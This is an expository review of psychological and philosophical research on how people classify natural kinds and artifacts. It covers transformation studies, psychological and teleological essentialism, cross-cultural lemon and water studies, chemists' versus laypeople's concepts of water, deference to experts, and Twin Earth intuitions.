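### Foods don't fit the division

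If natural kinds survive changes that artifacts don't, people should judge bread, an artifact, as they judge a ball, and an apple, a natural kind, as they judge a cactus. Girgis, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in *To Be or Not to Be* with 189 people in the northeastern United States: children of four and five, children of six and seven, and young adults. In the first of two studies, participants saw pictures of someone cutting a thing up or crushing it with a hammer, then answered a question such as "Is this an apple or not an apple?"

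Adults said that apples, broccoli, bread and chocolate stayed what they were more often than branches and cacti did, and branches and cacti more often than balls and pencils. The second difference fits Keil's contrast between natural kinds and artifacts, but the results for bread and chocolate don't, because people make both and adults still treated them like apples. The six- and seven-year-olds also said that foods stayed what they were more often than the other items did, while the youngest children didn't distinguish reliably among the four groups.

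For the second study the researchers described the changes in words and added more items, including eggs, cheese, flies and clocks. They also added two changes, melting and taking out the insides. Processed foods now held up even better than natural ones. The figures show how often people said that the food was still the same kind of thing:

| Change | Age group | Processed foods | Natural foods |
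|---|---|---|---|
| Crushed | Adults | 96.5% | 90.5% |
| Crushed | Six and seven | 58.5% | 40.0% |
| Insides removed | Adults | 79.3% | 65.5% |
| Insides removed | Six and seven | 42.8% | 27.1% |

Girgis and colleagues conclude that people treat food as a domain of its own, in which origin, function and the amount of processing all matter. Function alone doesn't seem to explain the results, because a crushed apple is as edible as crushed bread. Only about 19% of adults' explanations for foods mentioned eating, with a similar figure for the six- and seven-year-olds.

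A simpler explanation is that several of the processed foods are substances. Any piece of cheese is still cheese, which isn't true of objects such as clocks. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they can't rule it out with their items, since the bread, chocolate and cheese were much the same all the way through. A comparison with non-food substances such as wax or clay would help. People are also more used to cutting and mashing food than to smashing a cactus with a hammer.

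These results aren't directly comparable with Keil's, because a crushed apple doesn't end up looking like something else. Participants only had to say whether it was still an apple, and about a third of the adults in the first study answered "still the same" every time.

### Which changes do people agree about?

Nearly everyone agrees that a simple artifact rebuilt for a new use has become a new kind of thing. People also agree, except perhaps the very youngest children, that an animal in a costume is still the same kind of animal. Adults agree that crushed food is still the same food. Nearly everyone accepts that an animal has become something else if its looks and behavior both change from within and the story doesn't mention its young.

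People disagree when the story gives them reasons to answer both ways. They are divided over an animal that looks and acts like a bee but has hummingbird offspring, and which answer the majority gives can depend on how the researchers ask. Keil's fourth graders scored high on stories about surgery on animals, but adults gave mixed answers when Asplin's interviewer kept to a script. Artifacts can cause disagreement too, since people may not call something a boat if its shape is strange enough, even when its makers built it to do a boat's job.

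## What do people believe stays the same underneath?

A ten-year-old can insist that the altered raccoon is still a raccoon without knowing what makes it one. The best-known explanation is psychological essentialism, the hypothesis that people believe the members of some categories share a hidden nature, or essence, that makes them what they are. In *Psychological essentialism*, Medin and Ortony (1989) proposed it as an alternative to the view that a concept is just a cluster of noticeable properties.

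### An essence nobody can describe

People supposedly expect an essence to determine whether something belongs to a category and to cause its observable properties. In this view, a tiger has stripes and roars because of whatever makes it a tiger. Other causes can interfere, as with the albino, mute and three-legged tigers that Ahn, Kalish and colleagues (2001) mention in *Why essences are essential in the psychology of concepts*. Someone who believes in a tiger essence can still count these animals as tigers, because they have the essence but not all of its usual effects.

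People can believe in an essence without knowing what it is. Medin and Ortony suggested that a concept contains a placeholder, like a blank on a form. The person believes that something belongs there and may fill it in later, perhaps after learning some biology. The psychologist Susan Gelman, who has studied these beliefs in children for over 40 years, writes in *Childhood Essentialism* that people assume the essence is internal, inherent and causally powerful, but have no more specific idea of it. One child in her studies said that every dog has "the same stuff" inside.

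The hypothesis describes how people think, not how nature works. Gelman considers essentialism a bias, and she points out that the members of a species don't all share an identical inner property. Species are distinguished by which populations interbreed.

People may believe that something has an essence without knowing what the essence is, so there is little point in asking them to describe it. Gelman compares the problem to finding planets around other stars, which astronomers infer from the planets' pull on the stars. Psychologists similarly look for judgments that make sense if people assume a hidden nature. But this evidence is convincing only if nothing simpler explains the same judgments.

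### Rabbits among monkeys and dogs without insides

Keil's operations are one source of these judgments. Another is a story in which a newborn rabbit grows up among monkeys and never sees another rabbit. In 1991, Gelman and Henry Wellman used stories like this to ask children whether the grown animal would rather have carrots or a banana and whether it would be good at hopping or climbing. By the age of four or five, children tend to say carrots and hopping. They can't be relying on the rabbit's behavior, because the story doesn't describe any, and its upbringing would suggest a banana and climbing.

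A third task tests what children infer from a category name. A child learns one fact about a flamingo and another about a bat, and then sees a blackbird that looks like the bat. When told that the blackbird is a bird, children of this age tend to think the flamingo fact applies to it. But when they have to categorize something themselves, they usually go by its shape or other visible features. Gelman's explanation is that classifying an ambiguous animal takes expertise that children may lack, whereas in the blackbird task a trusted adult has already classified it. This could be why Keil's kindergartners often accepted the surgical changes even though children their age do well on the other tasks.

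Young children also say that a dog without its insides can't bark or eat dog food. This is weak evidence for essentialism, because a dog without blood and bones would be dead. Transplant stories avoid this problem. *Young Children's Inductive Inferences Within Animals* describes an experiment in which many four- and five-year-olds expected an animal with a new heart to behave like the donor, even when one animal was a pig and the other a monkey. These children evidently thought that insides influence behavior, but they may not have thought that all pigs share one essence.

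Researchers can ask people directly whether an essence exists, as long as people don't have to say what it is. Ahn, Taylor and colleagues (2013), in *Causal essentialism in kinds*, invented categories such as "egoogles" and gave 31 Yale students one of two descriptions of each, with the same listed features. In one, egoogles were a kind of animal. In the other, a high school student had given that name to the animals on the even-numbered pages of a Google search. The students then rated whether all egoogles, and nothing else, shared something that caused their other features, "whether or not we know what that thing is".

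On a scale from 1 to 8, students' agreement that the members shared a cause averaged 5.77 for the kinds and 3.65 for the arbitrary groups. Ratings for the arbitrary groups may have been lower because students had another explanation of what the members had in common, which was their place in the search results. Ahn, Taylor and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which the arbitrary groups had features that happened to occur together, and students again believed more strongly in a shared cause for the kinds. But 5.77 is fairly mild agreement, and the students might never have thought of a shared cause if nobody had asked.

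Researchers also disagree about whether these tasks all measure the same belief. Gelman thinks the basic assumption is that categories are real and that people discover them. But children who give the essentialist answer on one task don't necessarily give it on another. For example, when first graders learn that a characteristic is inborn, they don't conclude that it can't change. A child could therefore expect the rabbit to hop and still believe that a surgeon could turn it into something else.

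### Strevens's simpler explanation

In *The essentialist aspect of naive theories* (2000), the philosopher Michael Strevens argued that the experiments can be explained without essences. In his view, essentialism explains children's inferences only because it credits children with beliefs in causal laws that link category membership to certain looks and behavior, in the form "something about being an X causes Y". To predict that the rabbit will want carrots, a child only has to believe that something about being a rabbit causes a liking for carrots, and needs no opinion about what that something is.

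The same idea explains why costumes don't fool children. A lion in a tiger costume has stripes, but they didn't come about the way a tiger's stripes do, so they aren't evidence that the animal is a tiger.

The two accounts are close, since a placeholder is also a belief in an unknown cause. But essentialists think people expect a single underlying cause for a kind's various traits, and expect every member to have it. On Strevens's account, people might equally suppose that a tiger's stripes and its fierceness have separate causes, or that some tigers get their stripes from their genes and others from their diet.

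Ahn, Kalish and colleagues replied with results that they think only essentialism predicts. In one experiment, four-year-olds heard that someone took a seed out of an apple and planted it among flowers. The children typically predicted that it would grow into an apple tree, although nobody had called it an apple seed. The researchers take this to mean that children don't need to be told what kind of thing something is. But the children could easily have worked out what kind of seed comes out of an apple, and then applied one of Strevens's laws.

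The evidence about shared causes is stronger. When people learn what causes objects' surface features, they prefer to group the objects by common cause rather than by appearance. In an experiment by Brooks and Wood, people learned categories that had no defining feature, yet almost all of them said afterwards that there must have been one. The Yale students' ratings support the same conclusion, and Strevens's account gives no reason to expect these results. However, Strevens based his case mainly on studies of young children, and Ahn, Kalish and colleagues accept that children may start with only his causal laws.

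There is also some evidence that young children don't automatically assume an essence. In *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, Noyes and Keil (2020) taught 240 American children about an invented social group, using general statements like "Boys like blue". The children understood that the group's traits weren't accidental, but four- and five-year-olds thought the traits came from upbringing. Older children attributed them to biology or upbringing, depending on which traits they had heard about. This fits Strevens's view better than essentialism, though children may think differently about animals.

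A more direct test would be to tell people that an internal illness has removed a tiger's stripes, and ask whether the tiger is likely to be less fierce too. They would have some reason to say yes if they believe that one hidden cause produces both traits, but not if they believe only in separate causal laws. For the altered raccoon, the dispute is about whether people think a single hidden fact makes it a raccoon, or just expect raccoons to have certain traits for some reason or other.

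### Is the essence a purpose?

Psychologists who accept the placeholder have usually assumed that people fill it with what they learn from science, such as that water is H₂O. The philosophers David Rose and Shaun Nichols think people fill it with a purpose, an idea they trace to Aristotle. They call this teleological essentialism, from the Greek *telos*, or goal. In a pilot study for *Teleological Essentialism* (Rose and Nichols, 2019), 82% of participants said the true purpose of bees was making honey, pollinating flowers or both, and 77% said the true purpose of spiders was spinning webs, catching insects or both.

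In the main experiments, scientists in a story did something to a bee. Tests then showed either that it still made honey and pollinated flowers or that it now only spun webs to catch insects. Participants rated the animal from 1 (definitely a bee) to 7 (definitely a spider). In one experiment they also rated what would hatch from its eggs.

| What people rated | Bee's purpose kept | Spider's purpose gained |
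|---|---|---|
| A bee that surgery has made to look like a spider | 2.57 | 5.73 |
| A bee with a spider's insides that still looks like a bee | 1.97 | 5.00 |
| A bee that has lived among spiders since hatching | 1.48 | 4.52 |
| Young of the surgically altered bee, with a bee as father | 2.10 | 3.41 |
| Young of the surgically altered bee, with a spider as father | 3.51 | 4.51 |

Changing the animal's purpose moved ratings of the animal itself by about three points on a seven-point scale. People were confident that the animal with a spider's insides was a bee if it made honey, which is hard to explain if they think an animal's essence is just whatever is inside it.

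Rose and Nichols rely most on the ratings of the eggs. If people were only matching the animal's behavior to their picture of a typical spider, its behavior shouldn't affect what they expect from eggs that haven't hatched. Yet the change of purpose raised the ratings by at least a point whichever species the father was. With a bee as the father, the average was still on the bee side of the scale, so the increase doesn't mean that most people expected spiders.

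Rose and Nichols extended the claim in *Teleological Essentialism: Generalized* (2020). The scientists in the story now made a hot plate look like a clock, a vulture look like a hummingbird, and the mineral magnetite look like coal. Purpose affected how people classified all three, although Gelman and others had held that people don't attribute essences to artifacts. To test inheritance, Rose and Nichols had the scientists put two things into a machine that "works just like fertilization in animals" and get a third thing out. Changing the hot plate's purpose affected what people expected to come out. But people have no prior beliefs about how hot plates reproduce, so participants may simply have relied on the most prominent fact in the story.

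### Purpose as a symptom

In *Against Teleological Essentialism*, Neufeld argues that participants treated an animal's purpose as evidence of a hidden cause inside it. If an animal that used to make honey now spins webs, something inside it has probably changed, perhaps its DNA. On this view, people still think the hidden cause makes the animal what it is.

This explains the result about the eggs, because an inner change that makes a bee spin webs might also affect its young. It also fits the ratings for the bee that lived among spiders and took up web-spinning. Those ratings varied widely, with some at the midpoint, as we would expect if the bee's birth and behavior were conflicting clues. Neufeld says the new insides aren't a problem either, because the essence may not be the "insides", and people can judge from the animal's behavior whether the operation changed its essence.

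Neufeld contrasts these stories with Keil's, in which the doctors' work explains the stripe and the smell, leaving no reason to suspect a deeper change. In Rose and Nichols's stories, she says, the new behavior is discovered only through tests and has no such outside cause. This doesn't quite fit the surgery story, in which scientists remove the bee's wings, insert something for making webs and train the animal to eat insects. Together, those changes could explain most of its new behavior, yet the average rating was 5.73, the closest to "spider" in the table. People may have assumed that the operation had deeper effects, but Neufeld's explanation works here only if they did.

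Rose and Nichols had already considered the objection that people were responding to behavior and not to purpose. They replied that spinning webs is evidence of a purpose, and that a spider prevented from spinning would still be a spider. Neufeld's argument has a similar structure, but it treats the behavior as a sign of a physical cause rather than a purpose. Stories that vary only what the animal does can't settle which view is right.

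Neufeld proposes a fairer test, in which a story changes an animal's appearance, its DNA or its purpose and states that the other two stay the same. If people take the essence to be a purpose, they should call an animal with a spider's looks and DNA a bee as long as it makes honey.

In *Are we Teleologically Essentialist?*, Joo and Yousif (2022) repeated Rose and Nichols's key experiments and got the same results. In two further experiments, internal changes affected judgments about living things at least as much as changes of purpose did. They conclude that purpose may be one important cue to what an animal is, but that it is premature to call people teleological essentialists. Their result counts against the claim that purpose matters most, but it doesn't prove that purpose matters only as a clue to what is inside. In *Against Arguments From Diagnostic Reasoning* (2023), Jeske Toorman objected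 to arguments like Neufeld's.

### Lemons and water in ten countries

If essentialism is a basic feature of human thought, people in different countries should answer these stories in similar ways. Machery, Olivola and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Is Identity Essentialism a Fundamental Feature of Human Cognition?*, which reports three studies with a total of 1,723 people. The first study compared ten countries on four continents, using two stories. In one, an explosion turns lemons into something similar to oranges. In the other, someone discovers a substance that looks, smells and tastes just like water but has a different chemistry. The essentialist answers are that the lemons are still lemons and that the new substance isn't water.

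The answers varied dramatically between countries. Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025), in *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, summarize how other countries compared with the United States:

| Participants | Lemon story | Water story |
|---|---|---|
| Indians and Indonesians | More essentialist than Americans | Less essentialist than Americans |
| Italians and Portuguese | Less essentialist than Americans | No difference mentioned |

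The results for India and Indonesia go in opposite directions, so we can't rank countries from least to most essentialist. People in different places may have different beliefs about what explosions do to fruit, or about how much chemistry matters to water. More educated participants also gave more essentialist answers, especially about water. Schools teach that water is H₂O, so education may affect what people think the essence is without affecting whether they think there is one.

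In the other two studies, essentialist answers also depended on whether the story described a transformation or a discovery, and on how the researchers worded the question. Machery and colleagues conclude that essentialist intuitions depend on culture and are easy to change. Olivola and Machery had already argued in *Is psychological essentialism an inherent feature of human cognition?* (2014) that essentialism is neither universal nor stable.

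Gelman accepts that cultures differ widely in which social groups they essentialize, but she says studies around the world consistently find essentialism about animals. For example, Ahn, Kalish and colleagues cite research in which rural Yoruba children in Nigeria, like urban children in North America, thought superficial changes could turn one artifact into another but couldn't turn one living thing into another. The ten-country study doesn't contradict these findings because it used a fruit and a liquid, not animals.

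Gelman also distinguishes the placeholder from what she calls definitional essentialism, which specifies what a thing must have to belong to a category. She cites the work by Machery and colleagues as an example of research on definitional essentialism. On her view, people could believe in a hidden lemon nature without having a rule about which changes a lemon can survive. They might also give the "nonessentialist" answer because they think the explosion changed the hidden nature itself, as some of Hampton's students apparently thought toxic waste had done to an animal.

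This defense, though, allows someone who believes in hidden natures to say either that the fruit are still lemons or that they aren't, so researchers can't predict the answer from that belief alone. They would also have to find out what the person thinks the explosion did and what the person thinks the hidden nature is.

### Being sure that something settles it

People who agree that there is a hidden nature may still disagree about what it is. Gelman describes a study in which Menominee children in the United States were more likely than children in three non-Native communities to say that blood carries an animal's nature. *Ancestry inferences from DNA testing results* says that people commonly take an artifact's nature to be its purpose and may take gold's to be its material. It adds that people may be unable to say what they have in mind.

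These differences rarely matter for ordinary animals, whose parents, insides and behavior all indicate the same kind. If one person classifies raccoons by their parents and another by their insides, they can agree about every raccoon they ever meet and never notice that they use different criteria. They will disagree only about an animal whose parents are of one kind and whose insides are of another, and then each may be confident that a deeper fact supports their answer.

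Others may be sure that some fact decides the case without knowing which. Rakoczy and Cacchione (2017) write that when people have to explain what a tiger's essence is, they mostly appeal to authority ("zoologists know") or to future research ("they'll find out"). Letting experts decide what a word applies to is called deference. It works well if the experts only have to look up a missing fact, such as an animal's parentage. But a zoologist could know everything about the altered animal's parents, insides and DNA and still have to choose which of these makes it a raccoon.

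## Do people call a liquid water because of its chemistry?

Most adults can say that water is H₂O, so they seem to have already filled in the placeholder for what makes something water. If they think a liquid is water because it contains H₂O, then how much H₂O they believe it contains should predict whether they call it water. The psychologist Barbara Malt (1994) tested this prediction in *Water Is Not H2O*, using four experiments with 159 undergraduates, and found that it often fails.

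### Why isn't tea water?

Malt's students estimated the percentage of H₂O in liquids that people call water, such as pond water, and in liquids that people call something else, such as tears. On average, they gave higher estimates for the waters. But they thought tears contained more H₂O than pond water, and they put tea at 91% and salt water at 83%. Both of those estimates are too low, but the students were right that tea contains more H₂O than salt water. Sea water is about 3.5% salt, and tea leaves add far less than that to a cup.

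The view that people call a liquid water because of its chemistry has stricter and looser versions, and the students' estimates of H₂O content are a problem for all of them. If only pure H₂O counts as water, the students should have rejected most of the waters, since they put most of them at 89% or less. If H₂O only has to be the main ingredient, they should also have accepted most of the other liquids, since they put most of those above 50%. The loosest version requires only some minimum percentage of H₂O, but any minimum low enough to include salt water, at 83%, also includes tea, at 91%.

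Other students rated how typical each water was and how central it was to human life. More typical waters tended to have higher H₂O estimates, but typicality was more closely related to centrality to human life. Malt concluded that people also consider what a liquid is for and where it comes from.

Chemistry could still matter despite these results. People might require a liquid to contain a fair amount of H₂O, then use other criteria to decide which of the many liquids that do should be called water. Testing this requires a liquid that contains no H₂O but otherwise resembles water, and philosophers have had to imagine one.

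### Is tea water under another name?

The philosopher Barbara Abbott replied that tea is water. People call it "tea" instead because that word is more informative, just as someone with a poodle doesn't usually say "I have an animal". On this view, Malt measured which names people use, not what they think the liquids are.

People can distinguish what a liquid is called from what it is. When Mazzuca and colleagues asked 15 Italians to guess something very similar to water but not called "water", six named the sea and five named rain, though presumably all of them thought that rain is water.

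It is less clear that people think of tea this way. *Under Pressure from the Empirical Data* (Miller, 2007) reports Abbott's view that people who say Sprite isn't water are speaking loosely, and would agree that it is water if asked to be more precise. Miller, citing Paul Bloom and Michael Strevens, objects that nobody has shown this. Abbott also suggested that "water" is vague about how many impurities it allows. That could explain why people are unsure about some liquids, but even a vague limit on impurities can't exclude tea and include salt water, because tea is purer.

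Bloom proposes that water is partly an artifact concept. People think of it as a natural substance with a hidden nature, but also as something with uses, such as drinking and washing. Making tea turns water into a different product, whereas salt water is still water, even if it is no good to drink.

Suppose fallen leaves stain a pond until its liquid has exactly the same composition as a cup of weak tea. If people call a liquid "water" because of its H₂O content, they should use the word for both the pond and the cup, or for neither. Abbott's account predicts that people will ordinarily call only the pond "water" but will agree, when questioned, that the cup contains water too. Bloom's account predicts that many people will keep treating the two liquids differently even after hearing that they are chemically identical, because somebody made the liquid in the cup to be tea.

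### Chemists and laypeople

Chemists should be the most likely to think of water as H₂O, so Mazzuca and colleagues repeated Malt's studies with Italian chemists and laypeople and added a new study. They registered their plans for the five experiments in advance but treated the one on similarity as exploratory.

In the first experiment, about 23 people in each group estimated how much H₂O was in 47 waters, and about as many did the same for 47 other liquids.

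| | Laypeople | Chemists |
|---|---|---|
| Waters: average estimate | 69% | 96% |
| Waters: lowest to highest | 46–82% | 85–99.5% |
| Other liquids: average estimate | 51% | 68% |
| Other liquids: lowest to highest | 26–82% | 6–96% |

The other liquids actually contained about 76% H₂O on average, so both groups guessed too low, though the chemists were closer. The ranges overlap in both columns. Even the chemists gave at least one liquid that isn't called water a higher estimate than at least one that is, so no cut-off percentage would separate the two lists.

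The laypeople thought that, on average, nearly a third of what makes up water was something other than H₂O. They may have been guessing at a quantity they had never considered, but they evidently didn't need to believe that a liquid was nearly pure H₂O to count it as water.

Mazzuca and colleagues then asked other participants how typical the waters were. Among laypeople, typicality correlated 0.87 with importance in human life and hardly at all with estimated H₂O content. Among chemists, importance alone explained 65% of the variation in typicality, and adding estimated H₂O content raised this only to 67%. This is a weak test of whether chemists care about H₂O, though, because the chemists thought nearly all the waters contained about the same amount.

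The two groups' similarity ratings also differed slightly. Both groups separated dirty waters, such as puddle water, from domestic ones, such as tap water. But the chemists also grouped swimming pool water, salt water and sulfuric water together, possibly because each contains a well-known chemical.

### "Only partly water"

Chemists and laypeople differed most clearly when they judged whether sentences were acceptable. In one experiment, 48 laypeople and 62 chemists judged sentences of the form "X is a type of water" and "X is only partly water". In another, 46 laypeople and 49 chemists judged "X is a type of water" and "X is mostly, but not entirely, water".

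Chemists and laypeople were about equally likely to accept that ordinary waters are types of water, although Mazzuca and colleagues had expected chemists to deny it. But chemists were more willing to accept that the same waters were "only partly water". Calculated from the published statistics, the odds that a chemist would accept this were about twice a layperson's for the waters and about four times as high for the other liquids. For "mostly, but not entirely, water", chemists' odds were about 2.4 times laypeople's across all the liquids.

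Chemists' greater knowledge of what is dissolved in a glass of water doesn't seem to explain why they said "only partly water" more often than laypeople. In the first experiment, laypeople gave much lower estimates of the waters' H₂O content than chemists did, so if both groups had taken "water" to mean H₂O, laypeople should have said "only partly water" more often. It seems that more of the chemists used "water" to mean H₂O in these sentences, while laypeople could regard a liquid as wholly water despite everything else they thought was in it. The comparison is indirect because the estimates came from different participants.

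Mazzuca and colleagues conclude that chemists have both the everyday idea of water and a chemical one, which becomes more prominent when a question is about composition. Education may also contribute, because more of the chemists had doctorates. Comparing chemists with historians who have doctorates, for example, would help separate the effects of chemistry and education.

The sentences also bear on the dispute about tea. People were about as willing to say "mostly, but not entirely, water" of the other liquids as of the waters, but they were much less willing to call the other liquids types of water. People, including chemists, apparently accepted that both were mostly water and still classified them differently. This is some evidence against Abbott's view that people count such liquids as water when they are being precise. But "type of water" may be a poor test of her view, since ice is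 water and few people would call it a type of water. The pattern fits Bloom's proposal better, although none of these experiments varied a liquid's purpose while keeping its composition the same.

In the last experiment, all 553 participants rated how abstract "water" and "H₂O" were. Laypeople found "H₂O" more abstract, while chemists rated the two about the same. Mazzuca and colleagues argue that essentialism predicts no difference, because both names should refer to the same thing. This doesn't follow, since a cook may know that table salt is sodium chloride and still find the chemical name more abstract.

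### Taking the experts' word for it

People who don't know what a liquid contains can still rely on chemists to tell whether it is water. Hilary Putnam thought that much of language works this way. Most people can't tell gold from a good imitation, but they can use the word "gold" because metallurgists know how to test for it.

People who track composition change their answer when they learn something new about what the substance contains, while people who defer to experts change it when the experts change theirs, whatever the substance contains. For example, astronomers voted in 2006 that Pluto was not a planet, though Pluto itself had not changed. People who stopped calling it a planet because of the vote were deferring.

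*Deference and Essentialism in the Categorization of Chemical Kinds* (Braisby, 2003) describes an early experiment in which Malt asked people about things halfway between two categories. For natural kinds, such as a tree between an oak and a maple, 75% chose "ask an expert". For artifacts, such as something between a boat and a ship, 63% chose "call it whichever you want". But people may ask for an expert's opinion and then ignore it.

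Braisby therefore kept the description of a substance the same and changed only the experts' verdict. In one story, you buy a bottle of water and learn that a new process has changed its chemical formula, though it still looks, smells and tastes like water. The other stories were about salt, soap and vitamin C. When the story included no verdict, people answered about half the time that the substance was still what the label said. That proportion hardly changed when the substance had an unusual feature, such as a strange smell.

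Another 60 students heard what "most chemists" thought. Students said that the substance was still water (or salt, soap or vitamin C) in 75% of answers when the chemists said it was, and in only 10% when the chemists said it wasn't. Half the students followed the chemists in all eight stories, six kept the same answers whatever the chemists said, and most of the rest followed them about half the time.

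Chemical expertise can't be the only reason, because another 60 students heard the opinion of "most shoppers" and it affected them too. They said "yes" 48% of the time when the shoppers said "yes" and 28% when the shoppers said "no", a gap of 20 percentage points, compared with 65 for the chemists. Some of the chemists' influence may therefore be ordinary conformity.

### Biologists and genetically modified salmon

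An earlier study, *Deference in Categorisation* (Braisby, 2001), used stories about genetically modified apples, potatoes, salmon and chicken that looked and tasted normal. When people were told only that the food was genetically modified, they said it was still an apple, a salmon and so on in 96% of answers. When nearly all of a salmon's genes came from animals that weren't fish, about half the answers were still "salmon".

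New participants then heard a verdict from biologists or shoppers. The table shows how often these participants said the food was still the original kind.

| What the story said about the food | Biologists say yes | Biologists say no | Shoppers say yes | Shoppers say no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified | 88% | 24% | 86% | 64% |
| Half its genes from a related kind, such as another fish | 86% | 23% | 71% | 45% |
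| Half its genes from an unrelated kind, such as an animal that isn't a fish | 63% | 27% | 44% | 31% |

In the top row, almost everyone accepted a genetically modified salmon as a salmon when not told what biologists thought, but only about a quarter of answers were "yes" when biologists had said it wasn't one. Experts can therefore change an answer that people had seemed to agree on.

The biologists had less influence when half the genes came from an unrelated kind, and many people refused to call the food a salmon even though the biologists did. Others objected to letting biologists decide at all, including one participant who wrote that what makes something an apple is "how it looks and tastes to non-experts".

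Braisby takes the results as evidence that people sometimes classify things by their hidden structure and sometimes by how they look and what they are for. He doubts that essentialism can explain the answers of everyone who didn't defer to biologists. An essentialist could reply that people may believe in a hidden nature without trusting biologists to judge it.

It is also hard to tell whether those who switched were deferring to the experts. Chemists who say that a liquid with a new formula is still water may know that the change was trivial. A person who cares only about composition would then have good reason to agree, just as they would trust a laboratory report. A better test would state exactly what the liquid contains and then vary the chemists' verdict. Each participant also read every story twice, once with each verdict, which may have suggested that they were supposed to respond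 to the experts' opinion.

### Who defers?

In *Categorisation, Deference and Cognitive Style*, Braisby and Hanlon (2010) gave the stories about modified food to 40 people, half of them students and half residents of a nearby neighbourhood. Of these, 53% always followed the biologists, 35% never did, and 13% did so for some foods but not others. So most of the disagreement was between people who each answered consistently.

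The participants also had to find a simple shape hidden in a complicated drawing. Psychologists call people who find this difficult "field dependent", because the surroundings seem to influence what they see. Of the more field-dependent half, 89% always deferred, compared with 23% of the others. Braisby and Hanlon suggest that field-dependent people rely more on outside information, including other people's opinions. If so, whether someone defers about salmon may depend less on their concept of a salmon than on how they respond to other people's views in general. But researchers dispute what the test measures, and some think it is mostly spatial ability.

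### Do experts discover the boundary or decide it?

People might defer to experts because they think experts have discovered where a category ends, or because they think experts have the right to decide. Charles Kalish tried to find out which in a 2002 study that Miller describes in detail. Kalish told 19 participants about disputes between experts, such as two biologists who disagree about whether an animal is a horse. Participants then rated, from 1 to 20, whether experts decide the boundary (low scores) or discover it (high scores).

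Well-defined categories, such as prime numbers, averaged 15, and fuzzy ones, such as friendship, averaged 4. Natural kinds averaged 12.5, only slightly on the side of discovery. Participants agreed just as weakly that natural kinds have sharp boundaries.

The averages hide differences between people and between kinds. Eight of the 19 participants gave answers that leaned towards essentialism for most of the natural kinds. Water was among the kinds that participants consistently treated as having a real, sharp boundary, but mouse and fish were not. The finding about water is surprising after Malt's results but compatible with them, because people may believe there is a fact about what water is and still go by a liquid's use or source when they decide what to call it.

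In another of Kalish's experiments, a committee of biologists had the authority to classify a plant that seemed halfway between a marigold and a dandelion. Participants favored further investigation more for natural kinds like this than for artifacts, for which they were more willing to let the experts set a rule. But they weren't convinced that an investigation had to produce a single answer. When two groups of experts classified the same thing differently, participants averaged only about 10 out of 20 on whether one group must be wrong. Braisby's stories always reported what "most" experts thought, so it is unknown what people who defer to experts would do if the experts were evenly divided.

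## Does a word like "water" have one meaning or two?

In the 1970s Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet much like ours. A clear liquid fills its lakes and rivers and quenches thirst, but it is made of an unfamiliar compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Is it water?

Putnam said that the liquid on Twin Earth isn't water, and most philosophers agreed. Until then, nearly all of them had held some kind of description theory, on which "water" applies to whatever fits the description speakers have in mind, such as a clear, drinkable liquid. The Twin Earth liquid fits that description, so if it isn't water, the theory must be wrong. Putnam and Kripke proposed that people attach the word to actual samples, and that it then applies to anything of the same nature, even if nobody yet knows what that nature is. Martí points out in *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms* that Putnam allowed for an exception.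 If the samples had turned out to share no hidden structure, their superficial properties would have decided what counts as water.

If ordinary people feel drawn to both answers about Twin Earth, "water" may have two meanings, one for H₂O and one for anything that looks and behaves like water. These meanings would be closely related, unlike the bird and the machine that "crane" can mean. "Book" works this way, since it means a bound copy in "drop a book" and the text in "translate a book." In *Ambiguous Reference*, Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon defend a view of this type, on which the meaning of a natural kind word can shift with the conversation. Some philosophers, though, could hardly imagine anyone disagreeing about Twin Earth. Tobia and colleagues quote Korman, who wrote that "it is hard to know what to do with such people" about those who lack the usual intuition.

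### Cats that turn out to be robots

Putnam also imagined discovering that all cats are robots controlled from Mars. He thought people would still call them cats, and would be right to, because the word had applied to those things all along. If only one pet turns out to be a robot and all other cats are mammals, the same theory implies that the pet was never a cat.

Braisby, Franks and Hampton (1996), in *Essentialism, word use, and concepts*, put such stories to 28 London undergraduates. In one, a pet called Tibby is a robot. In another, all cats are robots, including Tibby. In a third, scientists discover that parasites in cats' fur make the miaowing noise. The students also read similar stories about water, tigers, gold, bronze, lemons and oaks. After each story they marked several statements true or false, including these two:

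- "Tibby is a cat, though we were wrong about her being a mammal"
- "Tibby is not a cat, though she is a robot controlled from Mars"

On Putnam's view, the first statement is true and the second false if all cats are robots, and the reverse holds if only Tibby is. The students' answers matched this prediction 58% of the time for discoveries about a whole kind and 46% of the time for discoveries about one individual. They often gave both statements the same answer, which looks like a contradiction. The researchers repeated the experiment with 37 more students, and the table shows how often students gave both statements the same answer.

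| What the story reveals | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The whole kind has an unexpected nature | 31% | 15% |
| One individual has an unexpected nature | 34% | 20% |
| The whole kind lacks a superficial property, such as miaowing | 13% | 9% |

Braisby and colleagues argue that the students weren't contradicting themselves, because they could use "cat" in a different sense in each statement. The word could mean a feline mammal, which is what people had always assumed cats were, or it could mean one of those familiar creatures, whatever they turn out to be.

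If so, the students didn't seem to know they were doing it. In the second experiment, 27 of the 37 said that nobody could consistently give both statements the same answer, yet those 27 contradicted themselves about as often as the other ten. Some of the contradictions must have another cause, since students contradicted themselves about the miaowing parasites too. In the second experiment, the rate of contradiction was only 6 percentage points higher after a discovery about the nature of the whole kind than after the parasite story.

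The wording may have contributed, because the second half of each statement is true when all cats are robots. A student thinking mainly about whether Tibby is a robot might have marked both statements as true. Contradictions were much rarer for the simple statements "Cats do exist" and "Cats do not exist", at 4% in the first experiment and 7% in the second. Braisby and colleagues trust these simple statements less, because a student could take "cats" to mean just the creatures in the story, which exist whatever they are. Still, if students were switching between two senses, we might expect more contradictions here.

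### "There's a sense in which" it is water

Tobia and colleagues let people answer "yes", "no" or that the liquid both is and isn't water. They recruited 600 people and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension questions. Each person read about a liquid, a metal from an asteroid or a population of animals in Asia. In some stories the liquid, metal or animals looked and behaved just like water, gold or tigers, and in others they didn't, but their hidden structure was always different.

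| | Is and isn't | Simply is | Simply isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resembles water | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Resembles gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Resembles tigers | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Doesn't resemble water | 15% | 4% | 81% |
| Doesn't resemble gold | 19% | 11% | 69% |
| Doesn't resemble tigers | 25% | 0% | 75% |

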